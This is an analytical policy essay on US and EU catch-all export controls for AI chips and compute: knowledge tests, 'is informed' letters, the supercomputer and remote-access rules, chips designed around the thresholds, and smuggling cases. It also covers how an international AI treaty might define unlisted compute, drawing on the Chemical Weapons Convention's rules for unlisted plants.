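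In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which required a licence for any item the exporter knew was going to certain missile, chemical or biological weapons projects. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors uncovered more of what Iraq had bought, and in December 1994 the European Union put a catch-all into its first common regulation on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The CWC's rules for unlisted plants date from the same few years.

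### What counts as knowledge

The American catch-all controls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations cover most goods, software and technology that are in the United States or come from it, and some foreign products made with American technology. An exporter checks the control list and then Part 744 to see whether the sale involves a prohibited use or user.

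Most of these rules depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which BIS defines to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability". BIS can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. Sellers are therefore not protected if they never ask what a suspicious customer wants the goods for, though they probably are if they ask, check the answer and believe a convincing lie.

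### Weapons and military uses

The widest catch-alls concern weapons of mass destruction. Under BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), which reproduces Part 744 as of March 2024, an exporter needs a licence to send any item to a chemical or biological weapons project anywhere in the world. A similar rule covers nuclear explosives and nuclear plants outside international safeguards, but exempts a list of countries. BIS refuses a licence if the export would contribute materially to chemical or biological weapons.

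The missile rule covers rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries. It also applies if the exporter knows that the goods are for a rocket or drone in one of those countries but can't determine its range. The exporter then needs to apply for a licence, whereas under the ordinary test an exporter who didn't know the range could make the sale without one.

Americans also need a licence to support such weapons projects with goods that the regulations do not otherwise cover. Support includes financing, freight forwarding and taking a job they know may help the project.

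The rule on military buyers covers fewer items for some countries than others. According to BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, an exporter needs a licence for any item if it knows that the item is for a military use or user in Russia or Belarus. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the rule covers only items on a separate list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* reproduces that list, which opens with large shipments of depleted uranium in the shielding of X-ray units. So for China, the rule is a second control list with an end-use test attached.

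The definition of a military user is broad and includes the armed forces, the national police and any organisation whose work is meant to support military items. BIS publishes the names of some military users, but an exporter must still check unlisted buyers in these countries. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed widening the rule and adding a category for users that give military support.

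### Supercomputers and chip factories

In October 2022 BIS extended the method to computing. BIS (2022) argued that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles and to speed up military decisions. It began requiring a licence for certain chips and computers bound for a supercomputer in China, and later applied the requirement to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

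BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high, and may include the gaps between racks and adjacent floors.

The type of chip does not matter. About 3,000 Nvidia H100s would reach the 32-bit threshold, and so would 5,000 slower chips that each do 40 trillion operations per second. An operator could stay outside the definition by spreading the machines out, but that takes a lot of room. With eight H100s to a server, 3,000 chips make 375 servers, which would have to cover more than 6,400 square feet, or about 17 square feet each.

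The definition is a poor measure of AI capacity because most AI work uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip built almost entirely for low precision could add a great deal of AI capacity but very little to the total that BIS counts.

The supercomputer rule is also only a partial catch-all. The February 2025 version of BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers only chips and computers in named entries of the control list. Some of these entries are for ordinary products that the list alone restricts only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, so for a sale to China they are in practice unlisted. But goods with no entry at all, which BIS labels EAR99, are outside the rule even if the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer.

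The rule on factories that make the most advanced chips goes further and applies to any item, including an EAR99 one, if the exporter knows that such a factory in China will use it to develop or make chips. Exporters who do not know how advanced the factory is still need a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

### Renting computing power

Rules about shipments do not cover the rental of chips that stay where they are. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

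BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, controls the supply of chips to the data centre instead. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. An AI chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. BIS adds up the capacity of linked sites and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

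The new rule applies only to chips already on the control list, so it does not cover unlisted ones. It may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

### When the government tells the exporter

BIS can require a licence for a specific sale, or for sales to a specific customer, even if the exporter has noticed nothing suspicious. A clause that recurs through Part 744 lets it do this by informing the company of an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a prohibited use. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can issue or direct one. If BIS gives the notice orally, it must follow up in writing within two working days. A company that receives a notice while its goods are in transit must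 stop the shipment until it gets a licence.

A letter prevents most disputes over what the exporter knew, because an exporter who has received one can't claim ignorance of the duty. It also lets the government act on secret intelligence without publishing it. For supercomputers, a letter can cover any item subject to the regulations, so BIS could use one to stop a sale of EAR99 cabling that the general rule allows.

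But a letter to one company does not bind its competitors, which may go on selling similar goods. To bind everyone, BIS can amend the regulations or name the customer publicly, for example on the Entity List, which identifies foreign organisations that exporters may supply only under special licence rules. An exporter that has received no letter must still apply for a licence if it knows enough about the sale.

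### The European rule

Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, whose current version dates from 2021, works similarly. *Dual Use*, from Austria's economy ministry (BMWET), summarises it as two conditions, a critical end use and knowledge of that use. The critical uses are weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and use as parts for military goods that were illegally exported from the EU.

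An American exporter that knows of a prohibited use must apply for a licence, while a European exporter that knows of a critical use must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require one. If the authority informs the exporter of such a risk first, the exporter needs a licence, much as it would after an American "is informed" letter.

Member states may adopt a stricter test. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia require a licence when an exporter has grounds to suspect a critical use. A seller in Antwerp can therefore need a licence for a sale that would not need one under Article 4 alone.

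The 2021 regulation added catch-alls for other goods. One covers unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations, and it takes account of what the exporter's own checks reveal (Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force*). Another covers goods on a member state's national list but not on the EU's. It applies only if the authority has informed the exporter, who has no duty to investigate (Bird & Bird's *New EU export controls*).

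Article 4 does not treat large-scale computing in itself as a critical use. A European authority could stop a sale of unlisted servers for nuclear weapons research, but the article gives it no power over a commercial AI cluster just because the cluster is big.

### One server shipment

Suppose an American company has an order for 50 servers from a cloud provider in Shanghai. Each server holds eight accelerators, each capable of 40 trillion operations per second at 32-bit precision and 80 trillion at 16-bit. These chips are too slow to be covered by the control list's entries on advanced AI chips, so the list doesn't require a licence to export them to China.

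The seller then works through Part 744 and finds nothing to suggest a weapons project. Servers of this class are on the separate list for Chinese military buyers, so the seller also checks whether the customer works for the army or the police, and finds no sign that it does. The last check is the supercomputer rule, which has a threshold of 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision. The 50 servers total 16 petaflops, so if they are going into a room of their own, the seller can ship them without a licence.

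If the customer is adding the 50 servers to a hall that already has 190 petaflops in the same space, the total is 206 petaflops and the sale needs a licence. BIS would normally refuse the licence, although it decides case by case if an equivalent foreign product is available without one. Whether the sale needs a licence therefore depends on where the servers are going, which only the customer knows for certain.

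If the customer also asks for network switches for 650 servers, or has announced a large AI cluster at the delivery address, there is a high probability that the servers are for a supercomputer, and the seller needs a licence. If the customer gives a plausible account of a small translation service and nothing contradicts it, the seller doesn't have to apply for one. Unlike the missile rule, the supercomputer rule has no clause for an exporter who can't determine the size of the system. But if BIS has sent the seller a letter about this customer, the seller must apply regardless of what it believes.

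If the same customer wants the servers for its data centre in Malaysia, the seller would need no licence under the supercomputer rule, even for a machine of 300 petaflops. That rule depends on where the machine is, and Malaysia is not under an American arms embargo. Other rules depend on where the buyer has its headquarters, but they cover only listed chips. A Chinese company could therefore use unlisted chips to build a cluster abroad that it could not lawfully build with American goods at home.

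### Objections to catch-all controls

Companies can fairly complain that the knowledge test is vague. "High probability" has no numerical threshold, and an exporter may learn only years later that an investigator reads the evidence differently. BIS offers advisory opinions on doubtful cases, and under the European procedure the authority decides after the exporter reports what it knows. Some vagueness is also useful, because a precise rule would show evaders how much they could safely reveal to a seller.

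The checks also take up honest companies' time, while a dishonest company skips them. Under BIS's guidance on chip factories, proper checks include reviewing public information, market data, what the goods can do, and the customer's written statement of use. A large chip maker can employ staff for this, but a small reseller may have nobody who could recognise a supercomputer project. A rule that applies only after the government has given notice, like the EU's rule on national lists, would spare the reseller these checks, but it would miss every buyer that the government had not already identified.

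Enforcement of end-user controls has been uneven. In September 2025 BIS applied its controls on listed organisations to their affiliates as well, but in November it suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), this matches a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports.

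Exporters have also been unsure which rules were in force. In January 2025 BIS moved part of its licence duty for Chinese-owned buyers abroad into a wider new rule on AI chips, and that May it announced that it would not enforce the new rule. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that the older duty still applied, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) reported that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had added to the confusion. Defenders can rightly reply that a government needs to change export controls quickly, without renegotiating a treaty, but this flexibility also makes the controls easy to trade away.

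The most serious weakness of controls based on knowledge is that a buyer can lie. In its 2022 rule, BIS conceded that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had weakened these controls by making it harder to tell which goods were for restricted uses. BIS had a reason to stress this defect in its own rules, because it was justifying wider controls.

BIS has responded by relying less on what suppliers know. It told Americans that they need a licence to supply or service equipment for China's most advanced chip factories even when they cannot determine the precise use. Under the data centre rule of November 2026, a supplier whose customer withholds information about its own clients is presumed to know of a prohibited use. These changes give suppliers less reason to stay ignorant, but BIS would still need its own intelligence or an inspection to expose a false answer that looks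 complete.

### How this differs from the CWC's rule for unlisted plants

| | End-use catch-all | CWC rule for other chemical production facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What the exporter knows about the use or user, or a government notice | Yearly output above a set tonnage, whatever the purpose |
| Object | A transfer of goods, software or technology | A standing site |
| Who acts | The exporter, by applying to a government for a licence | The state, by reporting to the OPCW |
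| What the authorities learn | Details of sales for which an exporter seeks a licence | Location, owner, main activities and rough output of each declared site |

A trigger based on knowledge can cover a single pump, even if a quantity threshold would exclude it. But quantity is much easier to establish, because it is in the company's books. To show that an exporter broke a catch-all rule, a prosecutor has to prove what the exporter knew at the time of the sale. The catch-all is therefore closer to the CWC's general purpose criterion, which depends on intention, than to the duty to declare unlisted plants.

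A catch-all applies to transfers, so it doesn't cover equipment that a country makes and keeps at home. It also does little to control goods after they arrive. The American rules require a licence for some later transfers within the foreign country and for repairs, but BIS depends on people there to comply or on someone to inform it. By contrast, declared chemical plants stay on the government's list, and most are open to inspection.

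The exporter's government learns about one sale from each licence application. If it receives no applications for a country, the reason may be that nobody there is building a supercomputer, or that every buyer has lied without being caught. A gap in the CWC's declarations is easier to interpret, because leaving out a plant above the threshold is itself a breach. Other member states can also see the declarations, while governments normally keep licence files to themselves.

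The data centre rule of November 2026 partly follows the CWC's approach. It sets a quantity threshold, considers a site's capacity, and requires reports from the American companies it exempts in five countries. But the threshold counts only computing power provided to companies from restricted countries, so the rule does not cover a much larger data centre used only by its owner. Whether a licence is necessary still depends on what the supplier knows, and the reports go to Washington, not to an international inspectorate.

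## What end-use controls have done for AI chips below the listed thresholds

Since 2022 the United States has controlled AI chips with both a list of performance limits and rules that depend on the buyer or the use. Nvidia has designed at least three chips to fall just outside the list. Their history shows how fast a chipmaker can adapt to a published limit, and how well the other rules control chips it doesn't cover.

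### The 2022 limits and the chips made to fit them

The controls began on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 accelerator, and the coming H100, to China or Russia. Six weeks later BIS issued a general rule that added an entry to the control list for advanced AI chips, numbered 3A090, and another for computers that contain them. BIS also announced that it would normally refuse licences for China.

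The entry covered a chip if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS evidently set both limits to cover the A100, which can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, giving 4,992, and has links that run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

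A listed chip had to meet both conditions, so a designer could keep a chip off the list by missing only one. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed and cut the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. It confirmed the resulting chip, the A800, in November 2022, about a month after the rule, and the H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in 2023. Slower links slow training when thousands of chips work on one model, but programmers can partly compensate by reducing how much data the chips exchange. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

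That cluster would also have been too small for the supercomputer rule. At 32-bit precision, 2,048 H800s can do about 137 petaflops, and the rule starts at 200. Even if BIS had known where every chip was going, the cluster's size alone would not have triggered a licence duty.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry. Exporters had complained that nobody agreed on what counted as an "operation", so the bureau defined a new measure, total processing performance (TPP), with set criteria for calculating it. It also replaced the link speed condition with one based on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). Without a density limit, a designer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit,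 and joined them in a single package.

Under the new rule, a chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters could sell some lower-tier chips to China without a licence if they first notified BIS, which could object.

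| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | On the 2022 list | On the 2023 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP 32 points below the limit of 2,400 and a density below 3.2. Because the H20 came after the limits, it is clearer evidence that makers design around lists than the Novichoks, which came before the schedules.

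The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so an analyst would count it as 0.15 H100-equivalents. But it reads its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100, so it can often match or beat an H100 at running a finished model. BIS had chosen limits that suited training, which left Nvidia able to build a chip that was good at inference.

### Swapping a catch-all for a list

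BIS also made a change in the opposite direction in 2023. The 2022 rule had covered the chips and computers in the new entries and any other item on the control list that matched their performance. This catch-all depended on what the goods could do, so the exporter's difficulty was classifying the product, whoever the buyer was.

Companies found the phrase hard to apply. One commenter estimated that the new rules affected tens of millions of components, software packages and other items, each of which would need analysis or marking. Another asked about routers and switches, which process a great deal of data but are not computers in the usual sense. A third pointed out that an older entry for computers had a different performance limit, and that nobody had explained which limit applied to sales to China. According to another comment, firms unsure of the rules might refuse lawful sales to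 be safe.

BIS replaced the phrase with new paragraphs in nine named entries, and said that it had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment. Exporters could now look up whether a product was covered, but a product in any other entry, however powerful, would escape until BIS amended the list. That gap was probably small, since BIS knew which entries contained computing equipment. At the same time, BIS extended the licence requirement for AI chips to more than 40 countries, because Chinese buyers had been using firms in third countries.

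A government that already knows the goods well can do this. It could not have written the nine paragraphs without the earlier catch-all, or at least without the comments on it.

### Control by letter

BIS has repeatedly used "is informed" letters before or instead of changing the list. On 23 October 2023 the government told Nvidia that the new limits took effect immediately for its data-centre chips, although the rule gave other exporters until 17 November. BIS had already rejected calls for longer notice, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

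Nvidia told investors that the US government had informed it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The government's stated reason was the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip with the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two, which closed the gap left by the list's measures. Nvidia took a charge of 5.5 billion dollars, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). AMD received a similar notice for its MI308 chip and warned of a charge of up to 800 million dollars.

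A letter requiring a company to get an export licence takes effect as soon as it arrives, but the government first has to decide to send one. When Nvidia received the H20 letter in April 2025, it had been selling the chip for more than a year, and the specifications were public. The A800 and H800 had also been on sale for months before BIS changed the list to cover them. Once officials have decided to act, a letter is quicker than a rule, but it can be reversed just as quickly. In July 2025, Nvidia said that the government would grant the H20 licences after all.

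Chips that nobody has yet measured are a harder case. In 2024 it emerged that a Huawei AI processor contained parts that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, had made for a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reportedly responded that November with a letter stopping TSMC's shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it followed with a rule for all manufacturers. A factory must now presume that certain chips made with the most advanced processes are listed AI chips, unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches that they are not (BIS, 2026).

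This requires the manufacturer to show that a chip does not exceed the limit, instead of requiring BIS to show that it does. The requirement hurts some honest designers because of where they are based. After BIS tightened the scheme in November 2026, designers headquartered in Israel could no longer qualify for trust automatically and would face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

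### Looking at countries, models and owners

The most ambitious attempt to go beyond chips was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted the world into three groups, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). Close allies had almost free access to advanced chips, and countries under an American arms embargo had none. BIS capped the total processing performance that each country in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could import, though operators could get more by passing a security certification. Universities and other small buyers were exempt. Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

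The rule came closer than any other control to rationing compute by country. It would have shown whether national caps can work, but BIS chose not to enforce it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

In place of caps, BIS issued guidance on how buyers use the chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the May 2025 package. If a data centre anywhere trains AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, its suppliers must treat this as a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The operator risks being added to the Entity List if the model could support such uses.

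This guidance adapts the old weapons catch-all to AI, but it is difficult to apply. A pump supplier can ask whether a plant makes nerve agent, but a server supplier would have to ask what a model will be used for after training, and the same model may be able to write advertisements and plan a military strike. The red flag therefore depends on who the customer is, which a supplier can find out.

Under the affiliates rule, now suspended, restrictions on a listed company also apply to any foreign company that is at least half owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies whose stakes of 30 and 20 per cent together meet the threshold. Once the rule operates, checking a customer's name against the government's screening list will not always be enough, because the list will leave out these affiliates. The rule extends controls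 to unlisted buyers, as a catch-all extends them to unlisted goods. Companies could still arrange ownership to avoid it, since a listed company that holds 49 per cent of a foreign company and controls its board does not automatically trigger the rule.

The rule applied for about six weeks before its suspension, which BIS extended in November 2026 without changing the text. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS set aside the public comments for later.

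### Licensed sales to China in 2026

As these rules spread to more buyers, Washington relaxed the limits on what China could buy. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, BIS moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, including Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. Nine months earlier, BIS had stopped sales of a chip with less than a sixth of the H200's processing performance.

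The licences limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received, and every shipment must pass testing in the United States. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the buyer must also screen its own customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips over a network. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports a 25 per cent tariff, which Washington collects because the chips pass through the United States.

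By May the US government had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing had discouraged the purchases, partly to help Chinese chip makers and partly from fear of hidden vulnerabilities. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more companies had licenses but deliveries were still negligible. Some chips reached China in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), which put each company's allowance at up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

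Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) described the halt as casting doubt on the whole arrangement. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

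For much of 2026, Chinese import policy kept more chips out of China than American licensing did, so it is a mistake to credit US export controls for that year's low deliveries.

### Smuggling and prosecutions

The controls clearly reduced lawful sales. China once accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but by early 2026 the company was forecasting none from there. How much smuggling made up for this is very uncertain. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips had reached China despite the controls by the end of 2025, according to *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), from the partisan outlet Blaze Media. That is between about half and nearly three times the number of chips waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026.

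Prosecutors have found only a small part of this smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 2 per cent of Epoch's lowest figure. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with smuggling AI servers using forklifts and shipping containers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and that AI servers were too big and heavy to smuggle.

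The same New York Times investigation found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on complying with American export law. End-use controls depend on what the seller knows, so they rely a good deal on these employees. The newspaper also estimated that Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding the team, based on the company's spending there, job listings and LinkedIn profiles.

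Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims that a model's starting values carry a pattern specific to the type of chip that generated them, that traces of it survive training, and that the latest models of four Chinese developers show the pattern of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. He made the claim on social media, and it needs independent checking. Even if he is right, the pattern would show what type of chip was used, not where it was. The developers could have rented Blackwells in another country, which was legally different from smuggling them for most of this period.

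### Chips that stay abroad

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, shows how hard it is to distinguish chip diversion from remote access. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it spent roughly two billion dollars on Nvidia processors, including H100s and H800s, and installed them in Malaysia and Indonesia. Investigators suspected it of passing chips on to China, and it also appeared to be serving Chinese customers remotely. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

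In September 2024 a BIS official visited one of Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. The Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which retells earlier New York Times reporting, says the visitors found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. They worried that someone would ship it elsewhere after they left, but they had no conclusive proof. The unopened boxes were consistent with smuggling, but also with a delayed building project.

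Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on its internal block list by the summer of 2025, but shipping records show that Megaspeed received more than $800 million worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips over the following eight months. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 26 months after the site visit and during a public scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

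The House of Representatives had also taken up remote use, passing the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). In November BIS issued its data centre rule, which, unlike earlier controls, can apply to chips already installed. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that, for example, a data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers needs permission if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. Data centres already providing such access have 90 days to get a licence.

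BIS also said in the rule's preamble that its older controls had always covered chips bought for a data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It said exporters who had read the rules more narrowly should report themselves. Many of them had reason to be surprised, because BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was outside its regulations.

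Because the rule counts only listed chips, a data centre abroad could rent out any number of H20s without triggering it. Those chips might be good enough for a Chinese developer that mainly wants to run models. BIS could close this gap by sending more letters if it learned of the data centre.

### What an international body would inherit

BIS has corrected its list faster than the CWC's members corrected theirs after the Salisbury poisoning. It needed about a year to deal with the A800, and its letter on the H20 took effect the day it arrived. An international body would find that speed hard to match, because the US government made those decisions alone, using its own intelligence and without asking China to agree. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, and the state whose purchases were in question might be one of them.

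Dependence on one government also has drawbacks for other countries. The Commerce Department could delay the Megaspeed listing against the wishes of other American agencies, and the US government set the affiliates rule aside to match a trade truce. A treaty member that relied on these controls would have had no say in either decision and no right to see the evidence. It might reasonably suspect that trade would influence the next letter more than safety would.

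Such a body also could not learn from the licence files where the world's compute is. Nobody applies for an export licence when an American company installs a hundred thousand H100s in Texas, or when a Chinese company fills a data hall in Guizhou with Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" its regulations, on the theory that Huawei depends on American technology, but the warning does not require the hall's owner to report how many chips it holds. Controls that push China towards its own chips increase the part of its computing capacity that exporters don't know about.

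A small part of the November 2026 rule produces the most useful information for a treaty. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with American headquarters if the parties file monthly reports. Each report gives the buyer and its ultimate parent, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports contain more than a government tells the OPCW about an unlisted chemical plant, but they cover only new transactions by American-headquartered companies in those five countries.

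Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the duty applies to every data centre, the Malaysian government will be able to add up the capacity imported, including capacity from chips that need no American licence.

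## How a treaty could define compute that is on no list

If Malaysia makes its data centres disclose their chips, it will have to decide which data centres the rule covers. An AI treaty would need a definition that works in every member state. The CWC's rule for unlisted plants measures production in tonnes, applies to plant sites, sets a lower threshold for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, allows some exemptions and uses a short declaration form. Each of these features could have a counterpart for compute.

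*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the nearest published model. The institute wants governments to halt the race to build AI far more capable than people. The paper's draft treaty covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, whatever chips it contains, and allows such clusters only in declared and monitored facilities. This rule is the core of the draft, whereas a category on the CWC's pattern would cover compute left off a list. That category has to be put together from several precedents, so the definition further down is an illustration and its numbers are examples.

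### Chips, operations or power

A treaty could measure compute by the number of chips, the operations they can do per second, or the electricity they draw. The table applies all three measures to some hard cases. The Leonardo figures come from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023). The power figures for the H100s and the cryptocurrency mine come from Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements.

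| Machine or site | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with older accelerators | 13,000 | 4,100 | 10 MW |
| Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer without accelerators | 159,000 | 2,200 | 30 MW |
| 1,000 gaming cards (Nvidia RTX 4090) | 1,000 | 330 | 0.5 MW |
| One Cerebras WSE-3, a chip about as big as a dinner plate | 1 | 125 | 0.02 MW |
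| An average American cryptocurrency mine | Millions | 0 | 75 MW |

Counting chips gives the worst results. Fugaku would rank as 16 times the size of the H100 cluster, though it has only about a fifth of the cluster's capacity. A company could also shrink its count by buying bigger chips.

Electricity is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check, because the utility has the meter readings. But ranking by electricity puts the cryptocurrency mine at the top of the table, although a bitcoin machine can only compute one mathematical function. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Leonardo draws the same power as the H100 cluster but has less than half its capacity. A fixed limit in megawatts would therefore exempt more compute with each generation of chips.

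Operations per second come closest to measuring what matters, but the treaty would have to specify the precision. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones, so a limit that didn't state the precision would be ambiguous by a factor of two. Total processing performance, the American measure that multiplies speed by the number of bits, removes most of this ambiguity. Scher and colleagues also use it, and calculate a total of 253,184 for their 16 H100s.

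Some hardware is still hard to classify. Bitcoin machines do enormous numbers of integer operations, which the rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) counted. The rule excluded Bitcoin mines by counting only capacity "for AI training". Some experimental chips multiply numbers by combining electrical currents and have no separate operations to count, so governments would have to agree on a digital equivalent.

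Gaming cards are harder to classify. Three of the best cards of 2022 together match one H100 in arithmetic, although they have less memory and exchange data far more slowly. Scher and colleagues count hardware that could be repurposed for AI. On a literal reading, an internet café with about 50 of those cards would need international monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming cards and ordinary processors from their study, and leave open whether such chips could also be used to break an agreement.

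The best measure of unlisted compute is probably total processing performance, converted to H100-equivalents, with electricity use as a cross-check. For example, a site that draws 20 megawatts but reports only 500 H100-equivalents should be asked to explain what uses the rest of the power.

### Looking for a marker

An AI treaty would most likely restrict large training runs. Two hardware features might help identify sites that are close to being able to do them, much as phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine help identify chemical plants that are close to being able to make weapons.

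One possible criterion is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data much faster than ordinary memory can. Scher and colleagues say it helps distinguish current AI chips from others. It is sealed in the same package as the processor, so an operator cannot add or remove it later. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make it (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), so governments could count it at the source.

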